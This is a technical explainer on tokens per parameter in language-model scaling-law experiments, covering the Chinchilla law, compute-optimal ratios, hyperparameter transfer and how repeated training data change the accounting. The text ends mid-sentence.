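# Tokens per parameter in scaling-law experiments, and what repeated training data are worth

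## Parameters, tokens, epochs and loss

A scaling law for language models is an equation that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Large models cost too much for trial and error, so researchers train many small ones, fit the equation to the results, and use it to predict how a larger model will perform. They usually sort the small runs by tokens per parameter, which is roughly the amount of text divided by the size of the model. This ratio works well while all the text is new to the model, but it becomes ambiguous when developers run short of text and train on the same documents several times, because the model learns less from a passage on later passes than on the first.

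### Tokens and parameters

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens (common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks) and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that an English token is about 0.8 words, or about 4 bytes of plain text, with one byte for each ordinary English character. WebText2, the collection of web pages used for the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), contains 96 gigabytes of text, with 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 4.2 bytes and 0.7 words per token.

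Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Common ones pack 2 to 5 bytes into a token, and the one used by Meta's Llama 3 models averages 4.57 on English, according to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* by Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026). They trained 988 models with varying average token lengths and found that the best ratio of data to model size stayed almost constant when data was measured in bytes, but not when it was measured in tokens. So a tokens-per-parameter figure from one study applies to another only if their tokenizers are similar.

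Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training nudges all of them, batch after batch of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The symbol for their number is N, and researchers disagree about what to count. The sticking point is the embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the trends came out cleaner. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted them. (This is the DeepMind study that many call "Chinchilla", after the 70-billion-parameter model that came out of it.)

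Whether to count embedding parameters matters mostly for small models, which are the ones scaling studies train. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used, a model with 12 layers and an internal width of 768 has about 85 million non-embedding parameters and 39 million embedding parameters. Counting the embeddings lowers its tokens per parameter by nearly a third. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, counting them lowers the ratio by about 5%. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, researchers must also choose whether to count only the active parameters or the total.

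### Loss

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that did come next. The model's loss is the average over many positions, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 3.0 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, equivalent to a random guess among 20 equally likely tokens. Some papers report the 20 instead of the loss and call it perplexity.

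Researchers want to predict held-out loss, the loss on text kept out of training. In a single pass over the data, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss already estimates held-out loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used a smoothed training loss for that reason. When data are repeated, training loss is no longer a reliable estimate, because a low loss on the fourth pass may only reflect memory of the earlier three. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of repeated data, therefore reports loss on a held-out test set.

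Nats per token depend on the tokenizer too. Longer tokens carry more information on average and are harder to predict, which is the reason given in *SuperBPE* (2025), a paper on tokens that span several words, for measuring loss in bits per byte:

bits per byte = (nats per token) / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

The correction can be large. *Parameter Golf* (2026) gives about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 for one of 8,192. If two models, one using each vocabulary, had the same loss of 3.0 nats per token, they would score 1.80 and 1.17 bits per byte, so the model with the longer tokens would be far better at predicting the text.

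Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, write it as tokens per byte times bits per token and show that the two factors do not cancel. They scored models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. These models would tie if the measure were independent of the tokenizer, but on English web text those with a vocabulary near 24,000 scored best. The problem arises only in comparisons across tokenizers, because nats per token and bits per byte rank runs identically when the tokenizer and test text are fixed.

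### Training compute

Researchers measure the cost of training in floating-point operations, or FLOPs: single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues gave the estimate that nearly everyone now uses. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2N operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, and this costs about twice as much, 4N. Over D training tokens the total is

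C ≈ 6ND

The 6ND estimate leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, but this omitted part is small in large models with short contexts. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations one by one for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND.

D here means all the tokens that the model processes, including repeats. A repeated token takes as much compute as a new one, so a model with 1 billion parameters that processes 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, however many of those tokens are repeats.

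### The three-term law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted the equation

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because a text never fully determines its next word. A/N^α is the loss added because a finite model cannot represent every pattern in the language. B/D^β is the loss added because the model has taken a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with N including embeddings and L in nats per token. With those exponents, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts B/D^β by 18%.

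For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the law gives a loss of about 2.58 (1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54). The constants hold for one corpus, one tokenizer and one training method, and other studies get different values.

The law also assumes that every token is seen once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) begins by criticizing this assumption, which Hoffmann and colleagues had stated openly. They defined B/D^β by what a single pass over D tokens can achieve, kept every run in their analysis to less than one full pass, and left repetition to future work. The Chinchilla model itself did repeat some data. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens took it 1.24 times through its main web collection and 3.4 times through Wikipedia, though Wikipedia was only 1% of the mix. In a single pass, D measures both how long training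 lasted and how much distinct text it used. With repetition these quantities differ, but the equation can include only one of them.

### Epochs, and one ratio that becomes two

An epoch is one pass over the training set. The unique tokens, U, are the tokens in that set, each counted once however often the model goes over it. "Unique" refers to places in the text and not to entries in the vocabulary: if the word "the" occurs a thousand times in the training set, it contributes a thousand unique tokens. With R epochs, the training tokens are D = R × U. Take a model with 1 billion parameters that trains for four epochs on 5 billion unique tokens:

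| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | N | 1 billion |
| Unique tokens | U | 5 billion |
| Epochs | R | 4 |
| Training tokens, repeats included | D = R × U | 20 billion |
| Tokens per parameter (TPP) | D/N | 20 |
| Unique tokens per parameter | U/N | 5 |

After one epoch, tokens per parameter (TPP) equals unique tokens per parameter. After four epochs on a dataset with 5 unique tokens per parameter, TPP is 20.

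The three-term law shows how much hangs on the difference. If repeated tokens were as good as fresh ones, the right value to enter for D would be 20 billion, and the predicted loss would be 2.58. If they were worthless, the right value would be 5 billion, and the loss would be 2.83. A quarter of a nat is a lot. Taken at face value, the law implies that a model would need about 40 times as many parameters to make up for it on 5 billion tokens. (That would be about 40 billion, while the largest models behind the fit had a little over 16 billion.)

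The number that best describes the run should normally lie between 5 and 20, but exactly where is an open question. The answer is usually expressed in terms of effective tokens, the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same loss.

The original papers use some symbols differently from this report. In the papers by Muennighoff and colleagues and by Lovelace and colleagues, R_D is the number of repeats, R − 1, so four epochs means R_D = 3. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, use D for the unique tokens. Villalobos and colleagues also use data set size to mean the number of tokens in the data set, and they warn against confusing it with the number of tokens seen in training.

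### Overfitting and weight decay

A model overfits when it learns details of its training text, such as the exact wording of particular passages, that do not help with any other text. Training loss then keeps falling while held-out loss levels off and finally rises. Kim and colleagues saw this when they trained a 300-million-parameter model on the same 200 million tokens too many times. Severe enough overfitting could reduce the run's number in the table to less than 5, because the later passes would then have done net harm.

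Weight decay is a common way to make it harder for a model to memorise stray details. It shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero. The usual strength is 0.1, a default that many developers took from earlier recipes designed for fresh data.

### Why the question arises now

Until recently, most developers of large language models could train for one epoch, without repeating data, and Muennighoff and colleagues describe that as the norm when they began. Training compute has since outgrown the available text. The research group Epoch AI finds in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If developers split such growth evenly between parameters and tokens, C ≈ 6ND implies about 2.2 times as many training tokens each year.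 Data sets have grown at least that fast. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that they grew 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, and another series from Epoch AI shows growth of 3.7-fold a year.

The supply of text grows far more slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of text on the indexed web grows by 0 to 10% a year, a range they settled on after finding that the available proxies conflicted. Kim and colleagues use 3%. Villalobos and colleagues also judge that only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on without significantly hurting the model. Lovelace and colleagues point out that developers also repeat text by choice, when they filter hard for quality and then use the best sources more often than the rest.

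The shortage already affects many languages and specialised fields. Muennighoff and colleagues report that, after filtering, one large public web collection has on the order of 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. They estimate that a model of about 7 million parameters would make the best use of compute in a single pass over that much text. This is less than a thousandth the size of the larger models in their experiments.

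## Why runs are compared at equal tokens per parameter

If a developer uses a model with 100 million parameters to predict how one with 10 billion would perform, the prediction depends on how much text the larger model is trained on. Most scaling studies increase the text in proportion to the parameter count, so that every run in the series has the same number of tokens per parameter (TPP). Researchers call such a series a ladder and each model size a rung. One justification for keeping TPP constant comes from the three-term law, and another from the way training settings behave. Both are based on experiments in which models were trained on each token once.

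### The best split of a compute budget

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to give up tokens to get a larger model: D = C/(6N). Putting this into the three-term law leaves a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, and setting the derivative to zero gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

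So at the optimum, the loss from limited size and the loss from limited data stand in a fixed proportion. Muennighoff and colleagues write the solution, which they take from Hoffmann and colleagues, as

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = G^(−1)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Dividing the second by the first gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = G^(−2)(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

Compute appears only in the last factor, and its exponent is zero when α = β. The best ratio is then (B/A)^(1/α) at every scale, because doubling both the parameters and the tokens shrinks their terms by the same percentage, so terms that balance in a small run still balance in a large one.

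For C4, a filtered collection of web pages, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353 to 54 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, with N including embeddings. These constants put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. The fit is not evidence that the ratio is constant, because Muennighoff and colleagues set α and β equal in advance. They did so because Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate on C4.

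When the exponents differ, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' main unrounded fit had α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which makes the best ratio rise by 22% with every tenfold increase in compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a colour-coded plot and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit had α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which makes the best ratio fall by about 6% per tenfold increase. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the best ratio more than triples under the original fit and falls by 30% under the corrected one.

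The corrected drift is also too small to distinguish from zero. The exponent on compute is −0.025, and the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report implies an uncertainty of about 0.036. These runs are therefore consistent with a constant ratio or with a slow drift in either direction.

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents are equal for a reason, and that both are one third. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, softmax shrinks the gradients so that the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. For the size exponent, they find that one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the model's width and another to its depth. The number of parameters N grows as width squared times depth, so width and depth each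 grow as N^(1/3) if the model's proportions are fixed. With both exponents at one third, the best D/N is the cube of the ratio of the data coefficient to the size coefficient, and the loss above E falls as C^(−1/6).

With the exponents fixed at one third, Liu and Gore's formula matches both the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and a separate family of models called Farseer. This suggests that one third is right but does not rule out nearby values. The more common theory derives the exponents from the statistics of the text, in which case they need not be equal. Liu and Gore call their own view a hypothesis that needs more verification. In their account, D matters because it counts optimisation steps, so once a data set is large and varied enough, repeating it could lower the loss much as new text would.

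### Parallel lines

The same law can be written in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N, which is just TPP as a symbol. Since N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6), equal exponents give

L − E = (A·M^(α/2) + B·M^(−α/2)) × (C/6)^(−α/2)

The bracket depends only on the ratio, and the other factor only on compute. On a log-log plot of L − E against compute, all runs at one ratio therefore lie on a straight line with slope −α/2. Changing the ratio moves the line up or down without changing its slope. A few small runs at one ratio are enough to determine the line, and the large model at that ratio should lie further along it.

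The C4 constants give the following values for a small and a large model at two ratios:

| Parameters | TPP | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss above E | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.556 | 3.43 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.306 | 2.18 |
| 100 million | 200 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.125 | 3.00 |
| 10 billion | 200 | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.221 | 2.09 |

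At either 20 or 200 tokens per parameter (TPP), the larger model uses 10,000 times as much compute and its loss above E is 5.1 times lower, so the slope is 0.177 in both cases (ignoring the sign). Comparing the small model at 200 TPP with the large one at 20 would give 0.188 instead, because part of the difference in loss would come from the change in TPP.

Extrapolation is much less accurate when every model gets the same number of tokens. If models of 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters each train on 20 billion tokens, tokens per parameter fall from 200 to 0.2. On a log-log plot of loss above E against parameters, the slope between neighbouring models shrinks from 0.21 to 0.14 to 0.08, because the data term stays constant and makes up a growing share of that loss. Extending a straight line through the two smallest models gives 0.26 nats above E for the largest,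 while the scaling law gives 0.41.

The bracket also shows how much a poor ratio raises the loss. With these constants, missing the best ratio by a factor of two in either direction raises the part of the loss above E by less than 1% at equal compute. A factor of four raises it by 3%, and a factor of ten by about 8%. Because small misses raise the loss so little, developers can overtrain, which means going beyond the compute-optimal ratio to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

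If α and β differ, lines at a fixed ratio are no longer exactly straight or parallel. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) shows that they are straight and parallel again if each run trains at the same multiple of the best ratio for its own budget. Their common slope is then αβ/(α+β). When the best ratio changes as slowly with budget as it does in the corrected Chinchilla fit, the choice between a fixed ratio and a fixed multiple hardly matters over the range of a typical ladder.

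### How well the lines predict

Gadre and colleagues tested the ratio form of the law on 104 models trained on three web collections. They planned ratios of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 for four small model sizes, from 11 million to 411 million parameters. They then added 1.4-billion-parameter models at 20 TPP and at the highest ratio each collection allowed, and 6.9-billion-parameter models at 20 TPP. From 20 to 640 TPP, the small models fell on nearly parallel lines.

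They never repeated data, so the amount of available text limited how many tokens per parameter (TPP) they could test. C4 has 138 billion tokens by their count, which limited the 1.4-billion-parameter model to 80 TPP. The larger RedPajama collection allowed the same model to reach 640 TPP.

For their main predictions, they fitted the law to five runs: the four small sizes at 20 TPP, and the smallest again at 320 TPP. This took about 100 GPU-hours. The fit predicted the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model at 640 TPP to within 0.7%, although that run used over 300 times as much compute as the five together. The error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 TPP was also 0.7%.

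These percentages make the law look a little more accurate than it is, because they are shares of the whole loss, including E, the part that no model can remove. With the constants fitted for RedPajama, an error of 0.7% in the 640-TPP run is roughly 2.5% of the loss above E, which is still far smaller than the 18% gap between the lines for 20 and 640 TPP.

They also used the predicted loss to predict average error over 17 benchmark tasks, which required adding one larger run to the fit. The predicted average for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was within 0.05% of the measured value in relative terms, but predictions for single tasks were sometimes off by tens of percent.

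The largest error in predicting loss on text from the training collection itself was 15.4%, for the same 1.4-billion-parameter model at 640 TPP. The model's loss was lower than the law predicted. Gadre and colleagues suspect near-duplicates are the cause, because a model trained on more of a collection is more likely to have seen something close to the test passages. If so, even a single pass over a large web collection contains some repetition, which can distort the measurement.

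The fits were much worse at locating the best ratio. Their estimates ranged from 3.4 to 7.4, depending on the collection, but runs at 5 TPP were clearly worse than the best available at the same compute, and runs at 10, 20, 40 and 80 were all close to it. Gadre and colleagues attribute the error to the runs chosen for the fit, none of which had a ratio below 20. A ladder at one ratio can predict further runs at that ratio well but provide little information about other ratios.

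The ratio also depends on how parameters are counted. In this study, N includes embeddings. The smallest model has a width of 96 and separate input and output tables for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and those tables make up about nine tenths of its parameters. Leaving them out would raise its ratio from 20 TPP to more than 200, so the smallest model has the same ratio as the others only if embeddings are counted.

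### Training settings that follow the ratio

Runs at 5 TPP also did not follow the common trend. Gadre and colleagues had tuned their settings at 20 TPP, in a search over 435 models, and reused them at every other ratio. They suggest that separate tuning at 5 TPP might have helped. This is plausible because the best value of at least one important setting depends on the ratio.

Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay at each step and then adds an update based on the latest batch of text. The decay also wears away what earlier updates contributed. The finished parameters are therefore roughly a weighted average of past updates in which recent ones count most. This average reaches back over about 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps, where the learning rate sets the size of each update. Dividing by the total number of steps turns it into a share of the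 training run:

averaging timescale = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × D)

Here batch size is the number of tokens per step. With a timescale of 0.1, the final parameters reflect roughly the last tenth of training.

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter (TPP) to find the best timescale. It closely followed a power law in TPP, with an exponent of about −0.52 (R² = 0.975). They put the best value at around 1.0 for 1 TPP and 0.01 for 1,000 TPP. These figures must be approximate, since starting from 1.0 at 1 TPP, the fitted exponent gives about 0.03 at 1,000 TPP.

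The law also held for larger runs that Bergsma and colleagues had left out of the fit. One run, of a 3.3-billion-parameter model at 30 TPP, used 1,000 times the compute of a 111-million-parameter model at 20 TPP.

If two runs differ in tokens per parameter but use the same timescale, at least one of them is badly tuned, so comparing them mixes the effects of scale and tuning. When the ratio is fixed, a researcher can find the best timescale on a small model and use it for larger ones.

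Setting the weight decay slightly wrong usually raises the loss only a little. For a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter (TPP), tuning it lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805. For a 610-million-parameter model at 20 TPP, tuning it made no difference at the best batch size and lowered the loss by about 0.03 at the largest. But differences between competing training methods can be just as small. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) finds that most of the gain credited to a scaled form of weight decay in Muon, a newer optimiser, came from unequal tuning.

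The best batch size depends on the number of training tokens, D, rather than on tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues found that, whatever the number of parameters, the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss, grew as about D^0.4. The critical batch size, at which a model needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given loss, grew as about D^0.5. Larger batches shorten training by cutting the number of steps, but the saving shrinks beyond the critical size. If a researcher keeps tokens per parameter fixed and trains a model ten times as large on ten times the tokens, the optimal batch size is therefore about two and a half times as large.

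Earlier studies had tied batch size to compute or loss. When every model in a series is trained at the same number of tokens per parameter, model size, training tokens and compute all rise together, so each seems to explain the trend in batch size. Researchers needed runs at several ratios to identify the number of training tokens, D, as the explanation.

All of this describes training in one pass. Bergsma and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Wang and Aitchison, who trained image models for many epochs and found that the best timescale stayed constant when measured in epochs. Neither set of experiments can settle which rule applies to a language model that reads the same text four or forty times.

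### Loss curves that coincide

Runs at equal ratios can be compared throughout training, not only by their final loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) took the loss curves of models of different sizes, subtracted the estimated floor E, and divided each curve by its final value. When they plotted the results against the fraction of training completed, the curves fell on top of one another, which they call collapse.

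The three-term law explains why. At the best ratio, the data term at the end of training is α/β times the parameter term. Earlier on, when the model has seen only a fraction x of its tokens, the parameter term is the same and the data term is larger by a factor of x^(−β). The loss above E, divided by its final value, is therefore

((α/β)·x^(−β) + 1) / (α/β + 1)

With both exponents at 0.353, the parameter count N cancels. After a tenth of its training, every model's loss above the irreducible loss E should be 1.63 times its final value, whether the model has 10 million parameters or 10 billion. When the exponents are equal, N cancels at any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, though the shape of the shared curve depends on the ratio.

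Strictly, this applies only when the learning rate stays constant, because otherwise the law doesn't describe the loss partway through a run. Most developers lower the learning rate during training, but Qiu and colleagues found that this changes the shape of the loss curves in almost the same way at every model size, so the curves still coincide.

Qiu and colleagues trained small models, with about 10 to 80 million parameters, to predict generated images and chess games. In the chess experiments, the best number of training tokens grew as N^1.02, so the best number of tokens per parameter was almost constant. When they made tokens grow as N^1.2 instead, the final losses got only slightly worse, but the curves visibly separated. Whether the curves collapse is therefore a more sensitive check than the final loss.

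In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in language models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, a thousandfold range of compute. The curves coincided when TPP, the AdamW timescale, and the learning-rate decay schedule were the same at every size. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in TPP and timescale, do not coincide.

Collapse shows that the models in a scaling ladder are consistent with one another. The paper also presents it as a sign of efficient training, but models that all used the same poor timescale would produce matching curves too. Evidence of good tuning has to come from elsewhere, such as the power law for the best timescale.

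Bergsma and colleagues then built a family of models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, in bands of 20, 80 and 234 TPP. They chose 234 because they estimated that a model trained at that ratio would need 62% fewer parameters but 67% more compute to reach the same loss as one trained at 20 TPP. The C4 constants used above give 62% and 69%. At a fixed TPP, compute is 6MN², so a model with a tenth of the parameters takes a hundredth of the compute.

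The small models also helped Bergsma and colleagues catch a fault in their first 1.8-billion-parameter run at 234 TPP. The smoothed training loss rose noticeably only after 90% of training, but a comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started at around 60%. They traced it to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss, fixed it, and restarted from an earlier point. They also showed that they could choose good settings for large models after 10 to 30% of training by matching the partial curves to those of small models.

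At 234 TPP, the curves of the larger Celerity models still drifted apart late in training. Their training loss fell more than expected, while their held-out loss fell as expected. Memorised or recurring text would produce this pattern, but the paper does not establish the cause.

### When the text repeats

Suppose a researcher has 20 billion unique tokens and wants to train a series of models of increasing size at 20 tokens per parameter (TPP). A model with 1 billion parameters trains on each token once. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 200 billion training tokens, so it repeats the data for ten epochs. Both runs have 20 TPP, but the larger has only 2 unique tokens per parameter, so a line fitted through the two runs mixes the effect of model size with the effect of repetition.

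One remedy is to shrink the data set for the smaller models. *Tune the Baseline First* describes a ladder of mixture-of-experts models, each trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. Each model trains on its web text once and on its code and mathematics four times, and the smaller models use proportionally smaller subsets of each source. Since web text makes up 60% of each batch, every model has about 84 unique tokens per active parameter. This keeps both the ratio and the amount of repetition constant, but leaves most of the available text unused for the smaller models.

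## The compute-optimal ratio and the ratios used in practice

A ladder works at any number of tokens per parameter (TPP), as long as every rung has the same number. One particular ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and it is usually taken to be 20. Measurements of this ratio on fresh text range from about 5 to more than 40, partly because researchers count tokens and parameters differently. Most developers now train at ratios far above 40, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

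### How 20 became the usual answer

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. They estimated that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, developers should therefore train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Large models of the time followed this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

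Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to conclude that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed the compute budget, trained models of several sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed, and took the lowest point of a curve through the losses. Third, they fitted the three-term law and solved it for the best ratio. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this conclusion by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, trained with about the same compute.

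The fitted law did not quite agree with the other two methods. At Chinchilla's budget, the law's published constants give a best ratio of about 60 tokens per parameter, and the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give about 18. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the corrected fit with three different parameter counts for the same models, and the best ratio stays near 20 with all three.

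Two papers from 2024 explain why Kaplan and colleagues' advice differed so much from Chinchilla's. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected three problems that had caused it. First, Kaplan and colleagues had left the final layer out of their compute estimates. That layer accounts for a large share of a small model's compute, so they underestimated the compute small models used, which made the best size seem to grow too quickly with compute. Second, their warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, was too long for small runs. Third, they had not tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. With these problems fixed, the result agreed with Chinchilla's. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute the difference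 to the embeddings that Kaplan and colleagues left out of N. The two explanations overlap because the final layer, like the embeddings, is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary.

### Newer measurements

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found a much lower ratio in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They trained standard transformers of five sizes at each of five compute budgets, using the Muon optimiser and text from FineWeb, a filtered web collection. The best ratio averaged 5.3 tokens per parameter, and four variants of the architecture gave 5.7 to 6.4.

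These figures count embeddings, which make up about half of the parameters at the smallest budget and a third at the largest. Without them the best ratio would be roughly 8 to 10. The remaining gap to 20 could come from the data, the optimiser or the small scale, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the best ratio changes with compute and found no significant trend (p = 0.087 for the standard transformer). Their largest budget was only about five times their smallest. Even the steepest decline other researchers have estimated would lower the ratio by about a fifth over that range, so they could easily have missed it.

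On English web text, Limisiewicz and colleagues found a best ratio of about 60 bytes per non-embedding parameter, which is about 13 tokens per parameter with Llama 3's tokenizer. Their budgets covered a wider range, from 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, but they used the same learning rate and batch size for all of them, which may have shifted the optimum.

Meta's estimate for its own flagship model is higher. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes test runs at budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs. Extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times the largest test budget, the results suggested a model with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. This is much higher than Limisiewicz and colleagues' figure. Both used the same tokenizer, so that cannot explain the difference, though Meta's training mix also contained code and other languages.

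### Does the best ratio change with compute?

The three-term law keeps the best ratio constant only if α and β are equal. The sharpest disagreement concerns the Farseer runs, a public set of 404 results for models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the three-term law to them, and also a version that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power:

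L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

In the three-term law, the power k is 1, and extra data lower the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. On the Farseer runs, k was 0.41, so extra data help a large model more than a small one. The value of k does not change the formula for the best ratio, but it does change the constants in it.

Videau and colleagues also estimated the optimum without assuming either law, by smoothing the measured losses and finding the points where 1% more parameters lowers the loss as much as 1% more tokens. In both these estimates and the new law, the best ratio falls as compute grows, to between 20 and 40 at 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, whereas in the three-term law it rises slowly, to about 380.

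Part of this gap is already present at 4.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, the compute used by the largest runs in the fits. At that budget, the fitted trends give about 290 tokens per parameter for the three-term law and roughly 50 to 140 for the others. The rest comes from extrapolating the trends to nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The direct estimates favour the new law within the range of the data, but there is little evidence beyond it. On seven larger Farseer runs that neither fit had used, the average error in the predicted loss was 2.3% for the new law and 2.5% for the old one.

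Liu and Gore instead grouped the same runs by compute and found the best model size in each group. They concluded that this size grew as the square root of compute, which makes the ratio constant. Videau and colleagues' law implies that the ratio rises with compute on 134 runs of Meta's own, trained on web text, code and mathematics. They conclude that whether the ratio rises or falls depends on the data and the architecture, and they warn that poor tuning could also affect this.

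Other recent studies disagree too. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 672 models on filtered web text. The best model size grew with compute as C^0.575 and the best number of tokens as C^0.424, so the ratio of tokens to parameters fell as compute grew. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the ratio hardly changed with ordinary tokenizers and fell slowly in models that learn to group bytes themselves.

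| Runs | Analysis | Change in best ratio per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Hoffmann and colleagues, three-term law | +22% |
| Chinchilla | Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected fit | −6% |
| Farseer | Videau and colleagues, three-term law | +7% |
| Farseer | Videau and colleagues, law with power k | −22% |
| Farseer | Videau and colleagues, no law assumed | −28% to −29% |
| Farseer | Liu and Gore | none |
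| Meta's 134 runs | Videau and colleagues, law with power k | +18% |
| xLSTM study | Beck and colleagues | −29% |
| Ordinary tokenizers | Limisiewicz and colleagues, in bytes | about 0 (−12% to +16%) |
| Byte-grouping models | Limisiewicz and colleagues, in bytes | −11% |

A likely reason for the spread is that the loss is nearly flat around the optimum, so a small error in the fitted loss can move the estimated optimum a long way. As the previous section showed, missing the best ratio by a factor of two takes little extra compute. But with the same C4 constants, training at 380 TPP when the best ratio is 30 would take nearly three quarters more compute to reach the same loss. The disagreement over the drift therefore matters little for a budget ten times that of the test runs, but a lot for one thousands of times larger.

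### What the ratio depends on

If the best ratio is 60 bytes per parameter, the best number of tokens per parameter is about 60 for a model with single-character tokens and about 10 for one with SuperBPE's multi-word tokens, which average 6.2 bytes. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend matching bytes per parameter when moving a training recipe to a new tokenizer.

The best ratio still varies by language when measured in bytes. At a budget of 10^20 FLOPs, it was 58 bytes per parameter for French, 62 for English, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each in the standard encoding, so a Russian text needs more bytes to express the same thing. To isolate this effect, Limisiewicz and colleagues padded English text with dummy bytes until it was twice as long. The best ratio rose by about half, to 91, though it should have doubled if only the information in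 the text mattered.

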